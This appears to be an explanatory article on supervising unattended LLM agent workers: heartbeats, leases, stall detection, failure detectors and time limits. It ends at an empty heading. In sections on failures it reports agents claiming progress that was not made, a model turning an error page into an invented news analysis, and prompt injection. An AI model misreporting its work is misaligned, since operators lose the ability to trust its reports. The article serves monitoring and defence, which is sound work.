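# Heartbeats, stuck-worker detection, queue freezing and paging for unattended LLM agent workers, and who may unfreeze them

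## What is an unattended agent worker, and how does it fail?

An unattended agent worker is a running program that takes jobs from a queue and carries them out using a large language model (LLM), with no person watching. An LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, receives text and produces text in reply. It becomes an agent when it is given the means to run programs, edit files and send messages. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for reporting an agent's state, describes organisations deploying dozens of agents for work such as order handling, document processing and planning. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a smaller system, a personal assistant on a single computer that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner by chat message.

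Engineers have maintained background programs for decades, and most of what they learned applies to agents. The main difference is that an agent can run normally by every technical measure and still make no progress or do damage.

### The agent loop

A model by itself only produces text. To turn the text into action, a developer puts the model inside an ordinary program and gives that program tools: functions that read a file, run a set of tests, search the web or send an e-mail. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, describe the cycle that follows, which goes roughly like this:

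1. The program sends the model the job, a list of the tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a proposed tool call, for instance a request to run the tests in a certain folder.
3. The program runs the tool.
4. The program adds the result to the record and goes back to the beginning.

Each pass through the loop is a step. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or when the program reaches a limit on turns, time or money.

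The model acts on the outside world only through the surrounding program, which runs the tools that change files or send messages to customers, so somebody can block an action there. The record contains most of the information the model has. If an unlabelled error message gets into the record, the model's next answer may build on it as though it were information about the job.

### Jobs, leases and doing things twice

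A queue is a stored list of jobs. A job is one self-contained piece of work, such as "fix the failing login test" or "reply to this complaint". When a worker takes a job, it gets a lease, which is a time-limited claim that prevents other workers from receiving the same job. A worker that needs more time renews its lease. If the worker dies, the lease runs out and the queue gives the job to another worker.

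A separate program, the supervisor, watches the workers and can restart them or stop the queue. It has to be separate because, as Gosmar and colleagues point out, nobody can rely on an agent that has crashed, hung or been taken over by an attacker to report its own failure. Supervision usually starts with a heartbeat, a signal that each worker sends at regular intervals. A missing heartbeat indicates that something is wrong.

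Leases keep jobs from getting lost, but they sometimes cause a job to run twice. Suppose a worker emails an apology to a customer and crashes before it can mark the job as done. The lease runs out, a second worker picks up the job, and the customer gets two apologies. Emails, payments and database writes are side effects, meaning changes that a worker makes outside itself. Reading a file has no side effect, so repeating it does no harm.

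Engineers deal with this by making operations idempotent, which means that doing them twice has the same result as doing them once. Setting a customer's address to "12 Mill Lane" is idempotent, but adding £10 to the customer's balance is not. A programmer can often make an operation safe to repeat by attaching a unique key to each request and having the receiving system ignore any request whose key it has already received.

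This works well for an ordinary job, because the second run executes the same code on the same input and makes the same requests. An LLM job may make different requests the second time. The surrounding program usually draws the model's words at random from a range of likely continuations, so two runs that start identically can diverge at the first step. The starting conditions are also seldom identical. The first worker may have left files half edited, and the model may have changed, since some systems, including Wu's, switch automatically to another provider when the first is down. Wu, who writes that following instructions is "a distribution, not a contract", ran into a mild version of this problem when a program that read a model's output line by line broke because the model sometimes left a line out.

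The second worker in the example might word the apology differently, and a key computed from the text of the e-mail would then let both messages through. A key made from the job number and the type of action would catch the duplicate. But it would not stop the second worker from taking another path and issuing a refund instead of an apology, which would leave the customer with both.

### Five failures

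A worker can go wrong in at least five ways that matter to whoever is supervising it:

- It has crashed: the process has ended. Example: the computer runs out of memory halfway through an edit and the worker disappears.
- It is wedged: the process is alive and has a job, but has stopped advancing on it. Example: the worker is waiting for a reply from the model provider that will never come.
- It is looping: it keeps acting but repeats itself or gets nowhere. Example: the worker makes the same edit and runs the same failing test two hundred times.
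- It reports progress that is not there. Example: the worker marks a bug as fixed although the test program never started.
- It acts harmfully while in perfect technical health. Example: the worker sends a notice meant for twelve customers to all of them.

A supervisor that watches the worker's process can usually detect a crash easily, but one that only looks at finished jobs can miss it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 45% of the hand-crafted failures in *Who&When*, a public collection of failed agent runs, ended when the model provider's content filter caused a crash, after which the surrounding program put out a final answer that no agent had produced. Anyone counting final answers would have counted those runs as complete. The 45% is a share of failures in one collection, so it doesn't measure how often workers crash in daily use.

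Wedged workers are harder to detect, because from outside a hung agent looks like a slow one. Gosmar and colleagues argue that the health checks commonly used for web services cannot distinguish the two. Those checks test whether a process is alive and ready to serve, so a worker that has used up its budget of model calls can pass, as can one that is properly waiting for a person's approval. This is an argument from design, in a proposal that no standards body has reviewed, but the gap follows directly from what the checks test.

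Hou and colleagues define an "infinite agentic loop" as a path through the program that can keep triggering model calls, tools or other agents with no effective stopping condition. In one of their examples, from the open-source project bisheng, the program calls the model again whenever its last reply contained a tool call, with no cap on calls or time. Each web search adds to the record that the program sends back to the model, so every extra turn costs more than the one before. The loop may well end by itself, but that depends entirely on the model's output. If the repeated step has a side effect, the side effect repeats too. Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 projects and confirmed 68 such flaws in 47 of them. They examined only source code, so their count leaves out workers that do something slightly different each time and still make no progress.

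### False progress and healthy harm

Wu's study is the clearest account of a worker reporting things that did not happen. Over eight weeks in 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the assistant was failing while every automatic indicator showed no problem. In one, a logging bug saved a web server's error page where a later job expected news. The model turned the error text into an industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the source material mentioned no such crisis. The system then delivered the analysis as a routine digest. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". The system's 4,286 unit tests (small automatic checks of individual pieces of code) caught almost none of the silent failures. People found about 70% of them by reading the output and noticing something odd. The failures had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

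The incidents come from one system, and its owner classified them with an AI assistant and no independent reviewers. Wu also collected only silent failures, so the 70% doesn't apply to agent failures in general. Only 4 of the 22 incidents involved a model making things up. The rest were problems common to any long-running software, such as a skipped installation step or an error message that one part of the program suppressed before anyone saw it. An operator (the person responsible for the workers) who guards only against made-up output will miss most of what goes wrong.

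Test runs suggest that agent workers can't be relied on to correct their own errors. In 72% of the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) similarly finds that agents on long tasks rarely catch and undo their first mistake, which then affects the rest of the run. This pattern doesn't fit every failure, since in about 43% of the failed runs the trouble built up gradually, with no single turning point. Still, another program or a person could use the evidence that agents leave unused in the record.

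An agent can do harm while it appears technically healthy. One cause is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or an incoming e-mail, and the agent follows them. Gosmar and colleagues note that an agent compromised in this way keeps exchanging messages with other agents as if nothing had happened. Harm can also occur without an attacker, for example when the agent misreads a customer list. The heartbeats still arrive on time, the steps are quick and the jobs get done, so the only sign of trouble is in what the agent's e-mails contain and who receives them.

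Ordinary background jobs rarely have these last two problems in the same form. A nightly backup performs only the actions a programmer wrote beforehand, and it normally reports "done" from a line of code that runs after the earlier lines have succeeded. Such jobs can still go wrong. An invoicing program with a bad address list will bill the wrong people, and a component can degrade while its monitors report good health, which cloud engineers call gray failure. But an ordinary program cannot do anything outside its code, and it makes the same mistake in the same way each time, so a tester has a fair chance of finding it in advance. An LLM worker composes its actions during the run, from everything its tools allow. Its report is also generated text, and reads just as smoothly when the work was never done. In Wu's comparison, a gray failure leaves the monitor without a signal, while a fail-plausible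 failure gives the person a convincing false one.

### How long the jobs have become

All this matters more when agents work for longer than a minute or two without a person checking each result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks agents' time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that an agent is expected to complete with a given probability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads METR's chart as showing that the time horizon at 80% success rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to about 4 hours in early 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

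METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. It also cautions that the tasks are well defined, mostly in software, and have success criteria that a program can check, and that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person four hours might occupy a worker for about an hour.

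Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Naam, a commentator who thinks the benchmark charts are badly misleading, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, though the OpenAI number includes his own adjustment. Who is right about the trend makes little difference for supervision, because people have good reason to hand over longer jobs than they did in the spring, and on OpenAI's own estimate agents still fail to complete more than half of these longer tasks without help.

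### A night with eight workers

This example and its figures are invented. A software company leaves eight workers running overnight to edit code and e-mail customers. Each can finish 5 jobs an hour, or 40 as a group, and 30 new jobs arrive each hour, or 300 over a 10-hour night. Every worker sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds. A step normally takes under 2 minutes, but a full run of the company's tests takes up to 25 minutes.

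At 02:10, worker 3 hangs in the middle of a job. The other seven can still finish 35 jobs an hour, more than the 30 that come in, so no backlog builds up and the hang can't be detected from the queue's length. Until 02:35, worker 3's silence could just as well be due to a long test run.

At 02:40 worker 5 starts to email the wrong customers. Its heartbeats arrive on schedule and its steps take the usual time. The supervisor freezes the queue at 02:43, and the operator unfreezes it at 07:43.

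When something goes wrong, the supervisor has to detect and diagnose the problem, then either restart the worker or freeze the queue, which puts a lasting stop on new jobs and side effects. If the case calls for a person, the supervisor pages one with an urgent alert that repeats until someone acknowledges it. After a freeze, the workers' actions are reviewed, and then a person, or possibly a program, unfreezes the queue.

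## How does a supervisor know that a worker is alive?

Since a crashed worker can't report its own crash, the supervisor listens for heartbeats and treats a long enough silence as a sign that the worker has gone. It works like this:

1. At start-up, the worker tells the supervisor how often it will send a heartbeat, for example every 30 seconds.
2. The worker sends a short message at that interval, whether or not it has anything to report.
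3. Each time a message arrives, the supervisor notes the time on its own clock and restarts a countdown.
4. If the countdown runs out before the next message arrives, the supervisor marks the worker as missing.

The supervisor times the heartbeats, so the alarm goes off even if the worker is dead. A supervisor that waited for an error report would miss a power cut, a killed process or a broken network cable, because no report would arrive. However, the supervisor can't distinguish between these failures, because in each case it detects only that a heartbeat is missing.

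### The rule in the Agent Status Protocol

The Agent Status Protocol (ASP), which Gosmar and colleagues proposed as version 0.1 in October 2026, defines exact rules for this procedure. Agents send their messages to a status server, which handles the supervisor's listening. Dashboards, paging programs and other observers then read the collected state from the server.

When an agent registers, it declares a heartbeat interval of 1 to 300 seconds. Any message the agent sends counts as a heartbeat, but messages other programs send about it don't. If the server receives no heartbeat for 2.5 intervals, it must mark the agent as "unreachable" and notify the observers. An agent may never report itself as unreachable. The server still displays the agent's last known job but labels it as stale, and the agent's next message clears the "unreachable" mark.

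A multiplier of 2.5 leaves room for one lost heartbeat, because the next is due two intervals after the last one that arrived, and the extra half interval allows for network delays. An operator may change the multiplier, but not to less than 2, because then every lost heartbeat would set off an alarm. Gosmar and colleagues chose 2.5 by reasoning and offer no measurements to support it. Hazelcast, a program that spreads data over several computers, can wait much longer. Its manual page *Failure Detector Configuration* gives an example with a heartbeat every 5 seconds and a deadline of 120 seconds, or 24 intervals.

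### Eight workers and a 75-second deadline

In the overnight example, each of the eight workers sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds, so the ASP rule gives a deadline of 75 seconds. The countdown starts at the last heartbeat, so the supervisor notices a crash 45 to 75 seconds after it happens, ignoring network delay. Detection takes longest when a worker crashes immediately after sending a heartbeat, and is quickest when it crashes just before the next one is due, because almost 30 seconds of the countdown have already passed.

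Now suppose that the network loses 1% of heartbeats, each independently of the others. A false alarm requires two lost heartbeats in a row, and the chance of that is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. Eight workers send 23,040 heartbeats a day between them, so the supervisor will wrongly report a worker as missing about 2.3 times a day. Each further interval of patience makes false alarms a hundred times rarer and delays detection by 30 seconds:

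| Deadline | Time from crash to detection | False alarms, eight workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 intervals (75 s) | 45–75 s | about 2.3 a day |
| 3.5 intervals (105 s) | 75–105 s | one in a little over 40 days |
| 4.5 intervals (135 s) | 105–135 s | one in about 12 years |

A 30-second delay matters little for jobs that take 12 minutes or more. A false alarm can be worse, because the supervisor may give the job to a second worker while the first is still working on it, and the customer then gets two apologies. On these numbers, 3.5 intervals is a better choice than 2.5 for the overnight queue.

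However, these figures depend heavily on the assumption that heartbeats are lost independently. *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment that sent nearly 6 million heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan over one week, at about ten per second. Only 0.4% were lost, but the losses came in bursts, the longest of which lasted about two minutes. An outage of that length would block three or four heartbeats in a row from every worker on the same connection. With a deadline of either 75 or 105 seconds, all eight workers would appear to die within half a minute of each other. The twelve years in the last row is therefore unrealistic for most real networks. But if all eight workers go silent together, the supervisor can infer that the network or its own machine is much more likely to be at fault than eight separate crashes.

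### A slow worker and a dead one look alike

No deadline eliminates all false alarms. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) studies asynchronous systems, which have no upper limit on message delay, clock drift or the time a process needs for a single step. In such a system, nobody can tell for certain whether a silent process has crashed or is only "very slow", because a live process might take longer than any deadline the supervisor sets.

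Chandra and Toueg's answer is to accept a failure detector that makes mistakes and to define how good it has to be. They use two properties:

- Completeness: the detector eventually suspects every process that has crashed, and continues to suspect it.
- Accuracy: the detector makes only limited mistakes about processes that are still running. In the strictest version it never suspects a process before it crashes. In the weakest version it may go on making mistakes forever, as long as there is at least one running process that it eventually stops suspecting for good.

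A detector needs both properties to be useful, since it could be complete by permanently suspecting every process or accurate by never suspecting any. A heartbeat deadline easily provides completeness, because a dead worker sends nothing and its deadline always passes, but accuracy is harder. Chandra and Toueg describe a detector that lengthens its deadline for a process each time it learns that it wrongly suspected that process. In a fully asynchronous system, even this detector may keep wrongly suspecting every running process, so it can fail the weakest version of accuracy. In many practical systems, delays have a limit, even if it is unknown, so the deadline eventually grows long enough that the wrong suspicions stop.

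Chandra and Toueg also design their algorithms so that a bad detector can delay the work but can't make the result wrong. This is a sensible aim for a queue of agent jobs too, where a mistaken suspicion should only delay a job by a few minutes. They mention a cruder approach in an older system, Isis, which forces any suspected process to crash so that the suspicion becomes true. A supervisor can do the same by killing a silent worker before giving its job to another, if the supervisor can still reach the worker's machine.

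### Suspicion as a number

A fixed deadline gives a yes or a no. Hayashibara and colleagues instead compute a level of suspicion, φ (phi), which rises for as long as the silence lasts. The detector keeps a record of recent gaps between heartbeats and estimates from it how likely it is that the next heartbeat is still on its way:

φ = −log₁₀ P(a heartbeat arrives even later than now)

A supervisor that suspects a worker when φ reaches 1 should be wrong about 10% of the time. The figure falls to 1% at φ = 2 and 0.1% at φ = 3. Hayashibara and colleagues calculate the probability by assuming that the gaps between heartbeats follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the average and spread of the recent gaps.

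Suppose that the recent gaps between a worker's heartbeats average 30 seconds with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. After 40 seconds of silence, the chance that the heartbeat is merely late is 2.3%, so φ is 1.6. After 45 seconds, φ is 2.9. If the standard deviation were 15 seconds, the same 45 seconds would give a φ of only 0.8. The detector therefore waits longer when the network is erratic, without anyone changing a setting.

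Different levels of suspicion can also trigger different responses. Hayashibara and colleagues give the example of a master program that hands out jobs to workers. At a low level of suspicion, it stops sending new jobs to the silent worker. At a moderate level, it cancels that worker's unfinished jobs and reassigns them, and at a high level it removes the worker from its list. This suits agent workers well, because withholding new jobs does no harm if the suspicion is wrong, while reassigning a half-finished job can repeat its side effects.

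The probabilities should be treated with some caution because lost heartbeats don't fit a bell curve. In the first case above, one lost heartbeat leaves a gap of 60 seconds and pushes φ to 9, which nominally means that a gap that long has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring. At a loss rate of 1%, about one gap in a hundred is that long. In the test between Switzerland and Japan, the rate of mistakes fell noticeably as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 2 and again between 8 and 12. Hayashibara and colleagues attribute the second drop to single lost heartbeats. An operator should therefore choose the threshold from recorded gaps, not from the formula's error rate.

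The method is in everyday use. Apache Pekko is a toolkit for programs that run on many computers, and its *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* documentation describes the same formula with heartbeats every second. For eight workers on one network, a fixed deadline is probably good enough, and it is easier to explain to whoever gets paged.

### Asking instead of listening

A supervisor can also poll its workers, checking at intervals whether each is alive. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of computers, does this. It runs each program in an isolated package called a container, and a helper program on each machine checks the containers there by sending them a network request or running a command inside them. According to Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, this "liveness probe" runs every 10 seconds by default and allows 1 second for an answer. After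 three failures in a row, Kubernetes restarts the container. With those settings, a container that hangs fails its third probe 21 to 31 seconds later.

Gosmar and colleagues prefer heartbeats to polling. If every observer polls every agent, the traffic grows with the number of agents multiplied by the number of observers. Agents behind a firewall would have to accept incoming connections. Polling also misses anything that begins and ends between two polls. These are good reasons in a large organisation with many kinds of agent, but they matter less for eight workers and one supervisor. They also argue that a crashed agent can't answer a poll, but a supervisor can treat a missing reply as a failure, as Kubernetes does.

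Polling is more practical for software that nobody can modify, and ASP permits it for that purpose. ASP also allows the server to combine polling with heartbeats by sending an agent one request when its heartbeats stop. If the agent answers, the fault is probably in the reporting, not the agent.

With either method, a busy program can look dead. The Kubernetes documentation warns that badly configured probes lead to cascading failures, in which the system restarts containers slowed by heavy load, and the remaining containers take over their work and slow down too.

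Temporal, a system that keeps long-running jobs going when individual machines fail, uses heartbeats for work of unpredictable length. Its example is a job that might take anywhere from five minutes to five hours. An overall time limit would have to exceed five hours, so a crash in the first minute could go unnoticed for about that long. With a one-minute limit on the gap between heartbeats, the crash is detected within a minute. Temporal's *Long-Running Activity* also describes heartbeats that record the job's progress, so that the next worker can resume from that point. This works well for a program that copies 10,000 files in order. An LLM worker's heartbeat may record which e-mails have gone out, but the next worker may still choose a different way to finish.

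Temporal's margin is narrower than ASP's. According to a thread on the company's forum, *Long Running Activities Right Practices Questions*, Temporal by default sends a heartbeat after 0.8 of the time limit, or every 48 seconds for a 60-second limit. A single lost heartbeat therefore causes a false alarm unless the software resends it.

### Where the heartbeat should come from

A worker's heartbeats should not come from a side thread, which is a separate thread that runs at the same time as the agent loop. A side thread that only sends a message every 30 seconds is the easiest way to add heartbeats, but it keeps running if the agent loop hangs while waiting for a reply from the model provider. The supervisor then receives punctual heartbeats from a worker that has stopped working. Polling has the same problem if a side thread answers the probes.

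ASP therefore recommends sending heartbeats from the main work loop, so that they stop when the loop stops. It also recommends including a count of completed steps, which helps detect wedged workers.

A main loop has long stretches when it can't send a heartbeat. The workers in the overnight example need up to 2 minutes for a normal step and up to 25 minutes for a full run of the tests. A loop that sent a heartbeat only between steps would often miss a 75-second deadline. The operator could raise the deadline to more than 25 minutes, but then a crash would go unnoticed for that long.

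It is better for the loop to wait in short stretches. It starts the tests as a separate process, checks every few seconds whether they have finished, and sends a heartbeat whenever one is due. It can wait for a reply from the model in the same way. The heartbeats then show that the loop is running and able to react, but the worker can still be stuck while the loop sends every heartbeat on time, because the tests or the model's reply may have stalled.

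It also matters that ordinary code, not the model, sends the heartbeat. Asking a model every 30 seconds whether it is all right would take 23,040 model calls a day for eight workers, and the generated answers could sound reassuring whatever the state of the job.

### Who watches the supervisor?

The supervisor is also a program and can crash. If it does, the alarms stop, and to the operator this looks the same as a night with no problems. Something outside the supervisor has to check that it is still running.

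The usual remedy is for the supervisor to send regular heartbeats to a small, separate service, which contacts a person if one fails to arrive. The service should run on a different machine, preferably with a different network and power supply, because otherwise one fault can stop both. The supervisor should send its heartbeat from the loop that checks the workers, for the same reason that a worker should send its heartbeat from its main loop.

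*Big Brains, Tiny Board* (Sadler, Graham and Worley, 2026) describes a loss of data that happened without such a check. The paper presents Pupavision, a cheap instrument that photographs vials of fruit flies in an incubator to record when the larvae turn into pupae. An LLM agent on the instrument's small computer repairs software and checks on the experiment. During development, the program that took the pictures was unsupervised and relied on a separate live-video service. Somebody stopped that service while working on an unrelated dashboard. The pictures stopped too, nothing restarted them, and the instrument lost 51 hours of data before anyone noticed.

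Afterwards the builders moved picture-taking into a separate service that doesn't need the agent or the internet, and that the operating system restarts after a crash. They also added a check for stalled recording and an external heartbeat, in which the instrument sends regular signals to an outside service that messages the researcher's phone when the signals stop.

In a later 26-day run, the pictures kept coming even though the agent was logged out for eleven days. This is good evidence for keeping essential work independent of the agent, but weaker evidence for the phone alarm, because Sadler and colleagues don't describe a real failure that the alarm caught. The original outage is still instructive because the agent did nothing wrong. An ordinary program stopped for an ordinary reason, and no one was expecting a message whose absence would have alerted them.

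The outside service can also fail. The supervisor can watch it in return, so a failure goes unnoticed only if both fail at the same time. Gosmar and colleagues also suggest that if a monitoring agent falls silent, the agents it was watching should have reduced permissions until it comes back.

### Prompts that are also called heartbeats

Developers of LLM agents now use "heartbeat" in a different sense, for a scheduled prompt that wakes an agent or changes its direction. In Pupavision the word has both meanings. The instrument checks in with the outside service, and its agent also gets a daily "heartbeat prompt" to check the disk space, the age of the newest picture and any failed services.

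In OpenClaw, a personal agent program, a heartbeat is a scheduled turn in which the agent checks whether anything needs attention. The default interval is 30 minutes or an hour, depending on the login method. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses heartbeats to steer agents that search for better solutions to mathematical and engineering problems. Different heartbeats prompt an agent to write down what it has learned, to organise its notes after a certain number of attempts, or to reconsider its approach when its score has stopped improving.

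These prompts go into the agent, whereas a liveness heartbeat comes out of it, so a scheduler sending one is no evidence that the agent is alive. The agent's silence is often uninformative too. OpenClaw's default destination for heartbeat messages is "none", so an owner who hears nothing may have a healthy agent or a dead one. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a version for the company's Hermes agent that delivers the prompt only when the session is idle, so a session that hangs during a run would never receive it.

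A scheduled prompt can serve as a liveness check if the agent has to send its answer to a separate program that raises an alarm when no answer arrives in time. If the prompt runs every 30 minutes, a crash could still go unnoticed for half an hour or longer. An operator who reads that an agent product "has heartbeats" should find out which program checks for them and what it does when one is missing.

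## How can a stuck worker be told from an idle or slow one?

Even punctual heartbeats don't show whether a job is advancing. If they keep arriving but the worker has finished nothing for ten minutes, there are at least six possible explanations:

- The worker is idle: it has no job, and the queue lists no lease in its name.
- The model is slow: the worker has sent a request to the model provider, and the reply is still incomplete.
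- A tool is slow: a program that the worker started, such as a test run, is still going.
- The worker is waiting for somebody: it has asked a person for approval or passed part of the job to another agent, and the request is on record.
- The provider is limiting requests: it has refused a call because the customer sent too many, and the worker is pausing before it tries again. The refusal usually leaves an error message in the log.
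- The worker is wedged: it has a job and isn't waiting for anybody, but the call or program it depends on will never finish.

As with crashes, no time limit can separate stuck workers from slow ones without mistakes, but the supervisor will make fewer mistakes if it checks for the other explanations first.

### Four facts about the worker

The supervisor needs four facts for this check: whether the worker has a job, whether it is waiting by design, whether it has completed a step recently, and what it is doing now. A worker is waiting by design if its job can't continue until a person or another agent answers. To show completed steps, the worker keeps a progress counter, a number that it raises after each one. The supervisor starts at the top of this table and stops at the first row that fits:

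| Has a job? | Waiting by design? | Counter moved since last check? | Doing now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Nothing | Idle |
| Yes | Yes | – | Waiting for approval, input or another agent | Waiting |
| Yes | No | Yes | Anything | Advancing |
| Yes | No | No | Pausing after a provider's refusal, retry not yet due | Slow |
| Yes | No | No | Model call or tool run within its time limit | Slow |
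| Yes | No | No | Call or tool run past its limit, retry overdue, or no known activity | Wedged |

A looping worker counts as "advancing" here, because each repeated edit is a completed step. The next section covers other methods for detecting loops.

A supervisor should first check whether a worker has a job, using the queue's lease records rather than the worker itself. PROTEA's *Stale Job Reaper*, a guide to clearing stuck jobs in a system that doesn't use LLM agents, describes workers that show no processor activity while the database still lists a job as running many hours after it started. A supervisor that looked only at the workers would think they were idle and miss the stuck job.

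The program around the model has to supply the other facts, since it starts the calls and can detect when they end. Gosmar and colleagues note that an observer who sees only the messages between agents can't tell whether a silent agent is in a long model call, waiting for a tool or stuck. They recommend that the observer leave the agent's state blank instead of guessing.

### The progress counter in ASP

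The Agent Status Protocol has an optional rule for detecting wedged workers, which it calls "stalled". It works like this:

1. When the worker registers, it declares a stall time, which is how long it may go without completing a step.
2. It then includes its progress counter in every heartbeat and raises the counter whenever it completes a model call, a tool call, a message or some other step.
3. The server checks whether the worker has at least one job marked "working" or "retrying". Jobs that are waiting for input, for approval, for another agent or for their turn don't count.
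4. If the worker has such a job and the counter hasn't risen for the declared time, the server must mark the worker as stalled and notify the observers.
5. The first heartbeat with a higher count clears the mark.

Suppose a worker declares a stall time of 300 seconds and its counter reaches 412 at 02:10. If its heartbeats still carry 412 at 02:15 and its job is marked "working", the server marks the worker as stalled. If the model's reply arrives at 02:16, the next heartbeat carries 413 and the server removes the mark.

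The worker is not allowed to report itself as stalled, so the server always uses its own test to decide when to mark it that way. The worker may declare a maximum duration for a job, after which the server can mark the job as timed out even if the counter is still rising.

The rule has some gaps. Each worker has one counter, so if it has several jobs at once, progress on one hides a hang in another. The worker itself reports that a job is waiting for approval, so a mislabelled job could stay exempt indefinitely. The supervisor can guard against this by checking that somebody has received the request. A worker that pauses for a long time after a provider's refusal will probably count as stalled, because its job is still marked "working" or "retrying". Gosmar and colleagues report no trials of the rule, so its error rate in practice is unknown.

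### Logs, screens, tokens and processor use

Many agents don't keep a progress counter, so their operators have to infer progress from other signals.

Bernstein, a program that starts and supervises command-line agents, detects stalls with *ProgressWatch*. Every 30 seconds, *ProgressWatch* checks whether each agent's session log, the file where the agent records what it does as it works, has grown or has a newer modification time. After 120 seconds without a change it reports a stall, and after 300 seconds it reports that the agent should be killed.

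Log growth is easy to check and requires no changes to the agent. Bernstein supports the method only for Claude so far, and for other agents it just checks whether the process has ended. It also treats a missing log as one that isn't growing, so a wrong file path would make a healthy agent look stuck. Long tool runs are a more common problem. If the agent logs nothing until its tests finish, a 25-minute test run leads to a kill verdict after about 5 minutes. A looping agent looks healthy because its log keeps growing.

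Terminal output is less reliable, because spinning symbols and token counters can keep changing while the agent does nothing. The software vendor agent.ceo describes a watchdog that skips these status lines and compares only the line where the agent waits for its next prompt. It waits 5 minutes before intervening, since agents often pause to read a file or wait for a tool. If the agent stops again after a nudge, the watchdog waits three times as long.

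Token use is a better sign of activity than a moving screen, but a healthy worker uses no tokens during a test run, and a looping worker can use many.

Processor use can mislead. A healthy worker uses very little while it waits for the model's reply, because the model usually runs on the provider's computers. High use may come from programs the agent started and no longer needs. *maniac-killer*, a small tool for cleaning up after coding agents, targets web servers stuck in loops at 300% processor use (three fully occupied cores). According to its description, automatic killers can also end healthy agent sessions.

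An operator can combine two signals to reduce false alarms. PROTEA treats a job as stale only if it has been running for more than 6 hours and has recorded no event for 30 minutes. The second condition protects jobs that coordinate others, which may need to run for hours. But a job that hangs in its first minute goes unnoticed for 6 hours, which would be most of the night for the eight workers in the overnight example.

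### Time limits for the overnight workers

A limit of 5 minutes without progress is more than enough for the overnight workers' normal steps, but a full test run can take 25 minutes, and the supervisor would flag every test run longer than 5.

Suppose one job in ten needs such a run. With 300 jobs a night, that makes 30 false alarms, against perhaps one real hang. If the supervisor killed the worker each time, it would throw away at least 150 minutes of work to catch the real hang 25 minutes sooner than a 30-minute limit would. It would also kill the second attempt at each of those jobs at the same point, so the jobs would never finish.

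A single 30-minute limit prevents these false alarms. However, if worker 3 hangs at 02:10 while waiting for a reply from the model, the supervisor doesn't detect the hang until 02:40.

Separate limits for each kind of activity remove most of this conflict. The supervisor needs to know what the worker is doing and when it started. ASP heartbeats can carry a short code for the current activity, such as "model-call" or "tool-call", but ASP treats the code only as a hint and recommends setting stall times by agent or type of job. The operator would therefore have to add limits like these:

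| What worker 3 starts at 02:10 | Limit | Supervisor notices a hang at |
|---|---|---|
| A short tool call, such as sending an e-mail | 2 min | 02:12 |
| A model call | 5 min | 02:15 |
| A full test run | 30 min | 02:40 |
| A request for a person's approval | No stall limit | – |

A hung test run still takes half an hour to detect. The operator can shorten this by having the worker read the test program's output and count each finished test as progress. If no single test takes more than 3 minutes, a 5-minute limit between finished tests is enough.

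Several agent programs already set separate limits:

- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, aborts and retries a model call if the reply produces nothing for 5 minutes. Anthropic (2026) turned this on by default for all model providers in the summer. Anthropic also made calls to remote tools end with an error after 5 minutes without a response, and Anthropic set a 10-minute limit for helper agents whose replies stall partway through.
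- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has much shorter limits for some tools. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* gives defaults of 10 seconds to start an external tool server and 60 seconds for a call to one of its tools, but 30 minutes for each worker in a certain kind of batch job.
- OpenClaw can run Codex as part of its own agent. OpenClaw's *Codex timeouts and turn settlement* lists 90 seconds for most tool calls, 30 minutes for a shell command and a ten-minute window for certain approvals.

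Symphony, an OpenAI program that assigns issues from a project tracker to Codex agents, retries a worker after 5 minutes without any event from Codex and limits each turn to an hour, according to All Things How. The 5-minute limit suits long test runs only if Codex sends events while the tests are running.

Bernstein and agent.ceo's watchdog also use five minutes, probably more from convention than measurement. That is too short for some models. *feat(tui): expose stream chunk timeout config* (cyq1017, 2026) describes slow model servers that take longer than the limit to send the next piece of a reply. The agent program, CodeWhale, then closes the turn even though the server may still be working. The proposed fix keeps the default at 300 seconds but lets users change it.

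Operators can set better time limits by using their own records of how long each kind of call takes. Bernstein's *Lifecycle State Machines* describes a version of this for whole jobs. The limit starts at 15, 30, 60 or 120 minutes, depending on the job's size, and the program then adjusts it based on past durations.

OpenClaw no longer judges a whole turn by silence. It retired three settings that used silence as a time limit and now waits for Codex to signal that the turn has ended or failed, since neither silence nor a finished-looking message proves that it has. By default, a whole attempt may take up to 48 hours, and progress doesn't extend that limit. This avoids killing slow work, but 48 hours is far too long to protect an overnight queue, so the limits on individual calls have to catch most hangs. When an ordinary tool call exceeds its limit, OpenClaw gives the model an error and lets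 the turn continue. If the call was only slow, the turn loses that call, but stopping the worker could have lost the whole job.

### The cost of a wrong verdict

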